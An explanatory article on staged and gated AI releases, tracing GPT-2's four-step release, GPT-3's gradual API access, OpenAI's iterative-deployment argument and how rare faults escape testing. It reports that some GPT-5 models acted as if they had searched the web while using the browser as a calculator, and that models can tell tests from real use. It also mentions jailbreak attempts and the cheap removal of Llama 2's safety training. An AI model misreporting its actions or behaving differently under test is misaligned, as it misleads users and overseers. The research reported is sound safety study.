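# How AI developers announce staged and gated model releases

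## What staged and gated releases are

In a staged release, a developer makes an AI model available in steps, with time between the steps to find and fix problems. Gated access limits a model to users whom the developer or a government has approved. Companies often combine the two by letting a few approved organisations use a new model, monitoring the results, and opening the model to everybody else weeks or months later. OpenAI used the phrase "staged release" in 2019 for its language model GPT-2, and companies including Google and Anthropic have since described releases in steps.

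Developers often cite safety as the reason for releasing a model slowly, and say that the timing of the next step will depend on tests. Readers can compare such a claim with what the developer later did only if the claim was specific enough.

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. Many companies keep the file on their own servers, and customers send requests through a website, an app, or an application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from a customer's own software.

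### From the developer's staff to the public

Developers usually deploy a model internally first, which means their own staff and systems use it before, or without, any outside release. This can reveal faults that formal tests miss. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks had exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had not caught. It paused access, then built new tests from what it had learned.

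Outside testers from security firms, research groups or government institutes may come next, looking for dangerous abilities and weak protections. How much they find depends partly on the access and time the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts this access into levels. At the level that matches current best practice, testers can retrain the model without filters on the training material, change how it selects its words, and see the probabilities behind each choice. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a minimum testing time of 20 business days, and no leading company appears to have given outside testers more.

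In a limited preview, a small, selected group uses the model for real work. Anthropic began one in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that defend important software. General availability means that any ordinary customer can use the model. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, was released less than three months after that preview.

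Some developers also publish the weights for anyone to download. Few models go through all these stages, and a company that publishes weights may skip the preview.

Not all developers say which stages they use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they tell the public and found that seven disclosed the stages of their model's release. Google, one of the seven, described testing inside the company, then with trusted outsiders, then with a small portion of users. It said that it might also phase a release by country and language, and that products for people under 18 need additional testing first.

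### Why a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor use, cut off an account, switch the model off or repair its safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account checks. In 2026, for example, Anthropic suspended access to two of its models and later restored it. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. The new holder can retrain the model, remove its refusals and pass the result on without telling anyone. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Meta model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for under $200 of computing. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*,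 from the Partnership on AI, warns that after an open release developers will in effect be unable to decommission what others build from the weights.

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference by treating a model as both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this structured access, a controlled interaction that stops users from doing harm with the system and from getting around the restrictions by altering or rebuilding it. Both kinds of control are necessary because a user who can retrain the model can remove its restrictions.

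Withholding part of the information is a poor substitute. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive output. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found replacement code online and had the whole chatbot. No version of the package would have blocked the bad uses while allowing the good ones.

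Keeping a model on a server gives its developer only partial control. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) observes that approved users can share a screen or a password. Files that the developer means to withhold can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Withdrawing access also can't undo what users have already done with the model.

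### Solaiman's scale, and a term that has loosened

Solaiman places release options on a scale of six levels, drawn from systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, usually simple input and output through a website or app
- access through an API, which allows more research while the developer can still track use
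- downloadable weights
- fully open, with the training data and all other components public as well

More open releases let outsiders audit and study more but give the developer less control. In this scheme, gating is a separate choice from how open the release is. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download, but a fully open system has no gate by definition. Gating a download is unreliable because people share the files.

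The staged level is a little odd because it describes how access to a system changes over time, while the other five describe access at a given moment. Solaiman lists GPT-2 as staged because OpenAI first released it in stages, but notes that it might count as downloadable today.

A system's place on the scale also does not determine who can use it in practice. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates availability from access, which depends on money, equipment and skill. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, but running that model locally takes at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including the servers. Such hardware requirements slow the spread of a published model, but its developer still cannot recall it.

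The term "staged release" has become vaguer since 2019. With GPT-2, it meant that OpenAI published weaker versions before the full one and looked for problems between releases. For a model that stays on its developer's servers, it now means roughly that release starts narrow and widens later, and there is no agreement on what should start narrow. Others use the term to mean growing openness. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes a staged approach that begins with research papers, then adds an API, and ends with the weights.

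### What changes from one step to the next

A developer can change four main things between the steps of a release, and a single release can change more than one of them.

A developer may stage a release by model size or by number of users. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Google stages by number of users when it opens a model to a small portion of its customers before the rest.

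A developer can also widen the permitted uses in steps. In its June 2026 launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic lifted the restrictions on cybersecurity work for a group of software defenders. A small number of biology researchers would later get the model with its biology and chemistry restrictions removed but its cybersecurity restrictions still in place.

Finally, a developer can begin with strict safeguards and then loosen them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Fable 5 is the public version. Its classifiers (separate AI systems that detect possible misuse) pass requests about cybersecurity and most requests about biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious at launch, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests, and said it would narrow them later. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

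Permitted uses and safeguards overlap because developers often enforce rules about uses with a filter. They can also enforce such rules by vetting people. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its model to give medical diagnoses, so it turns away customers who plan to use it for that.

A release can be staged for reasons unrelated to safety. In the Fable 5 post, Anthropic also announced a rollout "in stages" for subscribers, who would have the model at no extra cost until June 22, then pay for use, then get it back as a standard feature. Anthropic did this to manage computing capacity because it expected very high demand. A reader who saw only the word "stages" could easily mistake this for a safety measure.

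### The parts of a gate

A gate is a point at which a release can stop. It needs a test, a criterion for passing, a person or body that decides, and a consequence if the result is bad, such as a delay, fewer users or stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* makes clear who decides on a release and what happens when a model reaches a capability threshold. If a model reaches the High threshold (a level of dangerous ability that requires stated protections), OpenAI does not deploy it until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The criterion for release is less firm, because the leadership that wants to release the model also judges what is sufficient.

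Announcements are often looser than frameworks. Here is an invented one, for a model that does not exist:

> Before opening Heron 2 to all customers, we carried out our most extensive safety testing yet, including 600 hours of attacks by outside experts. We are confident that the model is ready.

Every word of this could be true. It reports a test, but no result that would have kept Heron 2 closed. The experts may have broken through the safeguards twice or forty times, and "confident" fits either. Compare a second invented version:

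> Outside experts will have 20 working days to try to get Heron 2 to complete 50 attack tasks. We will release it to all customers only if they succeed on fewer than 3. Our head of safety will decide on March 1. If the experts succeed on 3 or more, only our 40 preview customers will have access until we have improved the safeguards and repeated the test.

Outsiders could hold a company to that. A company that writes the first version may still have had a criterion and kept it private, perhaps to avoid helping attackers, but then outsiders can't tell whether the test affected its decision.

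Real announcements tend to fall between the two. In its Fable 5 post, Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". As evidence, it reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to earn rewards for defeating them without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a general method of getting past the safeguards. It also disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards such a method in a brief period of testing. Its stated aim was to make any remaining jailbreak slow and costly enough for the company to catch it before people used it at scale. Anthropic did not say what result would have delayed the launch. Similarly, Google tests that its protections work before it expands a release, but its account of its stages does not define what counts as working.

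Wan and colleagues also found that seven of the 13 developers disclosed risk thresholds, the levels of risk at which a developer would withhold a model, test it further or release it normally. The index gives developers credit for disclosing thresholds, whether or not they keep to them.

### Where developers make these claims

The launch post is the document most people see. Readers can expect it to say what the model does, who can use it, when it becomes available and what it costs. It is also partly advertising. The Fable 5 post, for example, includes praise from early customers alongside its account of the safeguards.

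A system card is the developer's report on a model's tests, risks and protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to more than 300 pages and covers dangerous capabilities, attacks on the safeguards, the model's behaviour in tests and pilot use, and the work of outside testers. The card is also the place to look for doubts. In it, Anthropic judged that the model fell below its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but added that this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models, a caveat the launch post leaves out. Cards also change after publication, so anyone who quotes one should check which version they have. Two days after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the passages on one safeguard because it had changed how that safeguard worked.

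A safety framework applies to many models, including ones that do not exist yet. It links capability thresholds to protections and release decisions, so it is the most likely place to find a criterion that the developer wrote down before seeing the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies. OpenAI has two frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices fit Californian and European rules, while the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its own approach.

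In a risk report, a developer sets out its overall case about the dangers its models pose, which it updates in later system cards. In its system card for Fable 5, for example, Anthropic refers to its February 2026 risk report to explain why the model restricts help with building rival AI systems. In that report, Anthropic raised the concern that it might speed up developers with weaker protections.

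Developers sometimes publish these documents late or not at all. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google published the model card (its equivalent of a system card) for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers took up the matter. When a card comes out after the model, outsiders cannot use it to question the release beforehand.

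## 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. GPT-2 is a language model trained on text from 8 million web pages. It predicts the next word of a text, and can write whole articles by doing this repeatedly. In one example from the announcement, OpenAI gave GPT-2 two sentences about scientists finding English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, and it continued with a plausible news story that mentioned a Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. On subjects that were common in its training data, GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

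OpenAI, then a non-profit, had trained GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. AI researchers normally published their models with their papers. OpenAI published its paper and the smallest model, but at first held back the three larger models, the training code and the dataset.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
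| February 14 | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a small model while OpenAI withheld the larger ones for fear of misuse |
| May | 355 million | The risk was well below that of the full model, and many others could already train something similar |
| August 20 | 774 million | People had put the smaller models to good use, and there was little evidence of misuse |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | The model would help research on detecting machine-written text, and the field would have a complete test case of staged release |

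OpenAI first gave the sizes of the three smaller models as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later revised them, so accounts of the release use both sets of figures.

### The announcements and the headlines

OpenAI's February post, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), listed the uses the lab feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI called its decision to withhold the model an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It accepted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but said withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do about such systems.

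In February, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months, but it did not promise to release the larger models. The plan looked more like a partial release than a staged one. OpenAI first used the phrase "staged release" in May, when it updated the post.

The press was blunter than OpenAI. The Independent ran *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019), and TechRadar ran *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. Nieman Lab was more cautious, using "may be" and quotation marks in *A new AI fake-news generator may be "too dangerous to release"* (2019). TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of 'malicious applications'* was one of the few headlines to keep OpenAI's own wording.

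OpenAI did not call the model dangerous in any of its four announcements. It said it had concerns and was unsure about its own choice. The "too dangerous" headlines presented these concerns as a firm conclusion and left out the small version that anyone could download. The headlines had some basis, because OpenAI had briefed journalists in advance and gave fear of misuse as its reason for withholding the full model. Jack Clark, the head of its policy team, said in remarks quoted in BetaNews' *Fake news* that OpenAI was unsure because it had to experiment with the model to learn what it could do, and many people outside the company were better at imagining malicious uses.

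### What could have stopped the release

In May, OpenAI listed the factors behind its decision on the second model, including how easily people could use each size to write coherent text, how soon others would publish something similar, and how much demand there was for good uses. It did not say how it weighed the factors.

The August post came closest to setting a gate. OpenAI planned to release the full model in a few months, but wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter model could change the plan. It didn't specify how much misuse, or what findings, would be enough.

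### What the partners found

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reported what OpenAI and its partners had learned. The first version of the report came out in August and the final one in November. Most of its authors worked at OpenAI, so the lab was largely assessing its own decision. Four outside research groups had agreements to study the larger models before their public release. The final report contains results from two, at Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. The groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin were still working on bias and on detection.

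Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran the Cornell research, which tested whether people believed news stories written by GPT-2. In their first study, a person picked the best stories. Readers found those from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger models, the figure was about 75%, roughly the same as for a real New York Times article.

Kreps and McCain then repeated the test without anyone choosing the stories. For each model, 200 people each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The difference between the two largest models' scores was not statistically significant. No reader indicated that they thought a machine had written the story, though many could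 not follow its logic.

OpenAI cited this small final increase as a reason to release the full model. That is a fair argument for the last step, because the full model was only slightly more convincing than one already public. It does not justify the earlier release of the 774-million model, because credibility rose much more between the 355-million and 774-million models. The study that measured this most carefully dates from October, two months after the 774-million model came out. Every story in the study was also generated from the opening sentence of the same article, about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and fake reviews or phishing emails might have given different results.

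The Middlebury researchers tested whether GPT-2 could be used to produce propaganda. They fine-tuned four versions of the model, training each one further on writings from white supremacists, Marxists, jihadist Islamists or anarchists. They then had each version complete the phrase "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The models quickly learned the vocabulary of their sources and produced mostly consistent propaganda. The researchers had not yet tested whether people could tell it from propaganda written by humans.

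OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 even though a partner had found that the model could help extremists. It may have had good reasons, since writing propaganda was never the hard part of extremism. But OpenAI had not said in advance what findings would stop the release, so nobody outside the company could tell whether this one had come close.

### Detecting the text

Releasing GPT-2 would be less risky if platforms could reliably detect its writing. OpenAI's first detector was a simple program that compared word patterns. On samples split evenly between human and GPT-2 text, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, it was right 88% of the time for the smallest model and 74% for the largest. A stronger detector, built from a separate language model called RoBERTa, was right about 95% of the time for the largest model.

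That was still well short of what a platform would need. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would probably have to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human-written posts would flag 50,000 in every million. People misusing GPT-2 could also make detection harder by fine-tuning it. When OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of one of the company's earlier detectors fell to 76%.

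The Middlebury group tested a detector that missed most of the propaganda from their fine-tuned models but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's. They found it could still be useful, because even one or two flagged posts in a hundred from a single account could give investigators reasonable grounds for suspicion.

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI consulted security experts and watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but these discussions had declined by mid-May. Those involved showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues reported no sign that anyone had begun writing code for a malicious tool.

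OpenAI acknowledged that its search for misuse had limits. It divided possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources, and wrote that the top tier, which includes state-backed groups, was very hard to observe. It also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

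### Who else built the model

OpenAI could not stop others from releasing their own versions of GPT-2. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and it noted that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size version. Two days after that statement, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two graduate students at Brown University, released one.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis, gives the fullest account of these replications. It draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community between 2019 and 2021. The interviews also covered later events, so not all of them are about GPT-2.

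One of the interviewees was Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany who announced in June that he had reproduced the largest model and would publish it unless somebody changed his mind. Clark called him to explain the risks, including Russia's use of disinformation, but did not fully convince him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of highly advanced AI, told Leahy that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but that AI researchers needed a habit of caution before more dangerous systems arrived. Leahy agreed and kept his model private. It later turned out to be much weaker than the original.

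Several companies also delayed or limited their releases. Hugging Face, which made a chatbot, said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's schedule out of respect for colleagues, although it thought the fears of fake news were exaggerated. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the code but not the weights. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity.

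In September, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that gave users more control over the style of its text. Google was giving Leahy and the Brown students the computing power they needed for free. Gokaslan thought Google wanted to show how well its chips could train such models. He also estimated that a patient person could train one for less than $10,000.

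Shevlane judges the staged release a partial success. A malicious user would have had to wait about four to seven months to download something like the full model. The Brown version had been online for more than ten weeks when OpenAI released the full model. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had released larger models since August, and said it was completing the staged release to give future developers an example.

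### What people thought the decision was for

OpenAI's staff told Shevlane that they had several aims. One senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, said that colleagues tried the model during 2018 and wondered whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. That winter, Cameron used the model while waiting in an airport to write fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and was alarmed by how good it had become.

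The release also had what Cameron called a symbolic side. OpenAI wanted researchers to get used to asking whether to publish a model while the question still seemed faintly ridiculous, so they would be ready when it became urgent. It also wanted to shape the discussion before others did, because in January 2019 Google researchers had mentioned generating realistic long articles as an exciting use for one of their own systems.

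Many researchers outside OpenAI saw no reason to withhold the full model. GPT-2 did only slightly better than earlier models on one standard test, and its methods were ordinary. Some told Shevlane that knowledge is nearly always good for society, or that governments should deal with misuse. Others thought that withholding the model was pointless because somebody else would soon build the same thing.

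### The charge of publicity

A common complaint was that OpenAI had used the warning to advertise itself. Researchers objected on Twitter that reporters had known about GPT-2 before other scientists did, and one accused OpenAI of using the media to "hype up" its model. IEEE Spectrum also described complaints about self-promotion, alongside what it considered an overblown reaction in the media. OpenAI was moving away from non-profit status and raising capital in 2019, so onlookers suspected that the real audience was investors. (Anthropic faced a similar charge in 2026.)

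Shevlane explains that researchers were so ready to believe this because a lab that calls its model new enough to be dangerous is also claiming a breakthrough, and university researchers already felt that industry labs took too much of the credit. One critic thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model but had explained the decision badly, and to the wrong audience.

OpenAI replied that it also had to warn people outside the field, including governments and the public. A member of its policy team told Shevlane that AI researchers were a key part of deciding what to publish, but were not necessarily the people who could solve the problem of misuse.

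By Cameron's account, OpenAI wanted attention. That doesn't settle why, because a lab would need attention both to change how a field publishes and to attract money. The interviews are some evidence that the worry was real, since staff said they had felt it before the announcement. But they were describing their own motives after the event, and the critics were guessing at those motives from outside.

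### The charge of blocking outside checks

Other researchers complained that they could not test OpenAI's claims or work on defences without the model. Rowan Zellers led a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI that built Grover, a similar system designed to write fake news. Zellers told Shevlane that not releasing such models was the biggest danger, because researchers would have no answer when an attacker built one. His team found that Grover recognised its own output with 92% accuracy, and argued that this was a reason to release large models.

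OpenAI had several replies. It shared the larger models with its partners, and in May it published about 250,000 text samples from each model size so that anyone could work on detection. It argued that having more partners would make a leak more likely. Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing models could help defenders, but noted that it also enables misuse and that no defence is perfect. Their results weakened the case for Grover's approach, because RoBERTa, which was not built to generate text, was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of the same size.

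Still, the critics' argument held up better in practice. Researchers can train a detector for ordinary GPT-2 text from samples alone, but they need the weights to fine-tune the model and see what a determined misuser could do with it. Four partners could not do much of that work. Cameron recalled a colleague pointing out in April that OpenAI had nowhere near enough research to make good decisions about release.

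The restrictions also gave capable researchers a reason to build their own versions of GPT-2. OpenAI offered Zellers's group a demonstration version of one of the smaller withheld models, without the weights or any way to change how it chose its words. The group decided it could not do its research that way and built Grover. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2 but failed to get access.

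### What the wait taught

Most of what OpenAI learned about the model did not depend on releasing it in stages. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers worked with models that OpenAI shared privately, and could have done so even if OpenAI had released nothing to the public, though the delay gave them time. The public releases also let OpenAI see what people did with the smaller models, but this produced the weakest evidence on harm.

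There was some evidence that GPT-2 would do little damage in the near term. Producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, and the people who talked about misuse seemed unable to carry it out.

The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence than it seems. The public had the 774-million model for only 11 weeks before OpenAI released the full one. People had little time to build tools around it, and Solaiman and colleagues expected that an easy interface would one day let unskilled users do harm. Their monitoring could detect amateurs discussing plans in public, but finding the misuse itself would have required picking out machine-written text among ordinary posts. OpenAI's own results showed that such detection was unreliable, so a careful spammer who stayed off forums could have used GPT-2 all summer without OpenAI knowing.

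In a March 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had not observed "significant misuse effects" and that this had given it the confidence to release the full weights. It did not mention the copies that other groups had already put online, although Cameron had told Shevlane that these contributed to the decision.

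## 2020 to 2025: The argument that gradual release allows learning and correction

In June 2020, seven months after publishing the largest GPT-2 model, OpenAI began to offer its much stronger successor, GPT-3, without releasing the weights. Outside developers could apply to use the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this choice. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few organisations could have run such large models themselves. And because nobody could predict every use of such a model, it felt "inherently safer" to widen access gradually and keep the ability to withdraw it.

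OpenAI openly gave the commercial reason first. The API let the company both charge for GPT-3 and cut off a spammer, so choosing an API is not evidence of which purpose mattered more.

### From a private beta to open sign-up

OpenAI first released GPT-3 in a private beta, a trial for approved users. It reviewed each customer's product before launch, asking who would use the product, how freely they could generate text, and what the customer would do about misuse. Unlike with GPT-2, OpenAI offered a strong model from the start and then gave more people access.

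After 17 months, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries. It credited "safety progress", including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. It prohibited adult content because its systems could not reliably distinguish harmful from acceptable material. But OpenAI published no standard that the safeguards had to meet, and in 2020 it had not said what would end the beta.

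OpenAI published its best evidence for learning from release in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code. Once GPT-3 was in use, OpenAI caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. OpenAI had also limited how much text GPT-3 would write at a time because it associated propaganda with long articles. In a pilot study, the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger.

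The 2019 studies of GPT-2 had focused on news stories and propaganda, so OpenAI learned something from release that it had not learned from its research. Still, OpenAI was assessing its own policy and gave no figures by type of misuse. It also admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear rules.

OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 more quickly. According to *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users had access in March 2022. From April, 1,000 people a week joined them, and a paid beta in June expanded access to more than a million. By September anyone could sign up. OpenAI said real use had helped it build stronger filters against sexual and violent images, but again gave no figure.

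When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI (2022) called it a "research preview", but people could use it immediately and for free, with no waiting list, so it was close to general availability from the first day. OpenAI described the launch as the latest step in its "iterative deployment of increasingly safe and useful AI systems" and said that lessons from GPT-3 and Codex, its programming model, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. It asked users to report harmful answers and risks it did not yet know about, and people who sent feedback could enter a contest for up to $500 in API credits.

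By then, a step could mean a whole new product, with the previous product serving as its trial. A developer that follows this policy can call any launch a step, so outsiders can't tell from the word whether a launch is cautious or hasty.

### How OpenAI stated the policy

In a statement to a US Senate forum, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI defined iterative deployment as "careful deployment of successively more powerful AI systems", which lets a developer learn from the risks and misuse it observes. OpenAI gave the fullest early version of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. "A gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one," OpenAI wrote, because people and institutions would have time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and pass laws. Releasing weaker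 systems first would also mean fewer situations in which the world had only "one shot to get it right".

*Our approach to AI safety*, which OpenAI published in April 2023, added that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". OpenAI had tested and improved GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it, but still expected people to use and abuse the model in ways the company had not foreseen.

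In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander restated in simpler terms the argument that people can prepare better for very powerful AI, both technically and politically, if change comes gradually and they have real systems to think about.

Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI linked the policy to its view of how AI develops. It had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, in which case the only useful preparation would be to practise by treating weak systems with more caution than they seemed to need. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and thought it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

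In its post, OpenAI cited its 2019 handling of GPT-2 as an example of the older, sudden-jump thinking. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2 "in a concerning way". His complaint has some support, because the staged release of GPT-2 looks a lot like iterative deployment. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI itself described the GPT-2 release and then said it had seen the benefits of iterative deployment "over and over again", in releases of weights as well as products.

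OpenAI later revised the passage, changing "didn't release" to "initially didn't release" in its account of GPT-2, and "disproportionate" to "outsized" in its description of the caution. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the earlier wording in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025).

### The premises of the argument

The case for iterative deployment needs five things to be true, and each could fail.

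| Premise | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| Laboratory tests miss some harms that real use reveals | Better tests, or private trials, find the same faults before release |
| Early systems do limited damage | A system causes severe or permanent harm before anyone has learned from it |
| The developer sees what goes wrong | Nobody recognises or reports the fault, or the developer is looking for something else |
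| The developer can reverse it | The weights are public, the damage is permanent, or the developer is unwilling to give up what the faulty version does well |
| Society uses the time to adapt | New systems arrive faster than laws, schools and employers can adjust to the old ones |

The argument also assumes that lessons carry over from one system to the next. OpenAI cautioned in 2025 that findings from earlier models or different training methods are useful but not definitive. A company that had learned to stop GPT-3 from writing spam would still know little about a model that could operate other people's computers for a day.

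It was reasonable to assume that releasing GPT-3 would do limited damage, but only because the model was weak. In the Preparedness Framework it published in April 2025, OpenAI explained that it had until then been confident its models were safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable of severe harm in areas such as biology or cybersecurity. It now thought it was "on the cusp" of systems that were, and would need safeguards it could rely on. A developer can no longer release a model mainly to find out what goes wrong once the model is strong enough to do severe harm.

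OpenAI accepts that the policy has limits. In its 2025 safety post, it said it might restrict a riskier model to trusted users, or release tools the model had made but not the model itself. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it wrote that "obviously" no one should deploy superintelligent systems, meaning those far more capable than people, without being able to control them robustly. It has not said when learning by release should stop.

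There is better evidence that a developer can reverse some kinds of harm. OpenAI worked with Microsoft to find and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI pointed out that it could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines.

It is harder to judge whether society has used the time well. In September 2026, six years after GPT-3, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, worried in *An Alien Mind* that "no one is prepared" for what continued rapid progress would bring. If he is right, either gradual release has not given society enough time to prepare or society has not used that time, though people may still be better prepared than they would have been after a sudden jump.

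### A fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that a typical test set contains hundreds or thousands of questions, while models in public use answer billions of requests a day. A test of that size can easily miss a rare fault.

Suppose that a fault has the same small chance, *p*, of appearing in every conversation, and that conversations do not affect one another. The chance of getting through one conversation without seeing it is 1 − *p*. The chance of getting through *n* conversations is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. So the chance of seeing the fault at least once is

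1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations, the chance of seeing it in 10,000 tests is about 9.5%, so the developer will probably miss it. In a million real conversations, the chance is about 99.995%, and the fault will appear ten times on average. To have a 95% chance of catching it before release, the developer would need about 300,000 tests.

A clean test result therefore doesn't rule out faults that will appear often after release. If 10,000 tests find no fault, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 30 in 100,000. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a fault at that rate would appear about 150,000 times a week, and even the one-in-100,000 fault would appear 5,000 times.

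Real faults also cluster in particular kinds of use. A model might fail often with people who talk to it for six hours and almost never with anyone else. If the tests contain no six-hour conversations, running more of the same tests won't reveal the fault.

### Finding rare faults without the public

This arithmetic supports the claim that ordinary tests miss failures, but it doesn't show that the public must find them. Jones and colleagues developed a way to forecast rare failures from small tests. For each test question, they estimate how likely the model is to give a harmful answer, even if it doesn't give one when asked once. They then use the highest of these probabilities to project how high the worst would be in a larger set of questions. When they used 900 questions to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Such forecasts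 could give a developer useful warning, although a factor of ten is a wide margin when deciding whether to release a model.

OpenAI has tested a way to estimate, before release, how often a new model will give bad answers. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the older model's last answer and had the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then counted the bad answers. For faults that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

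It also reduced the problem that models can often tell when they are being given an ordinary test and may behave differently. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the material from each kind of standard test as a test, but only about 5% of real conversations.

The method greatly underestimated one behavior, in which some GPT-5 models used their web browser as a calculator while acting as if they had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2. They think most of the gap came from technical differences between the simulation and the live product, which engineers could fix.

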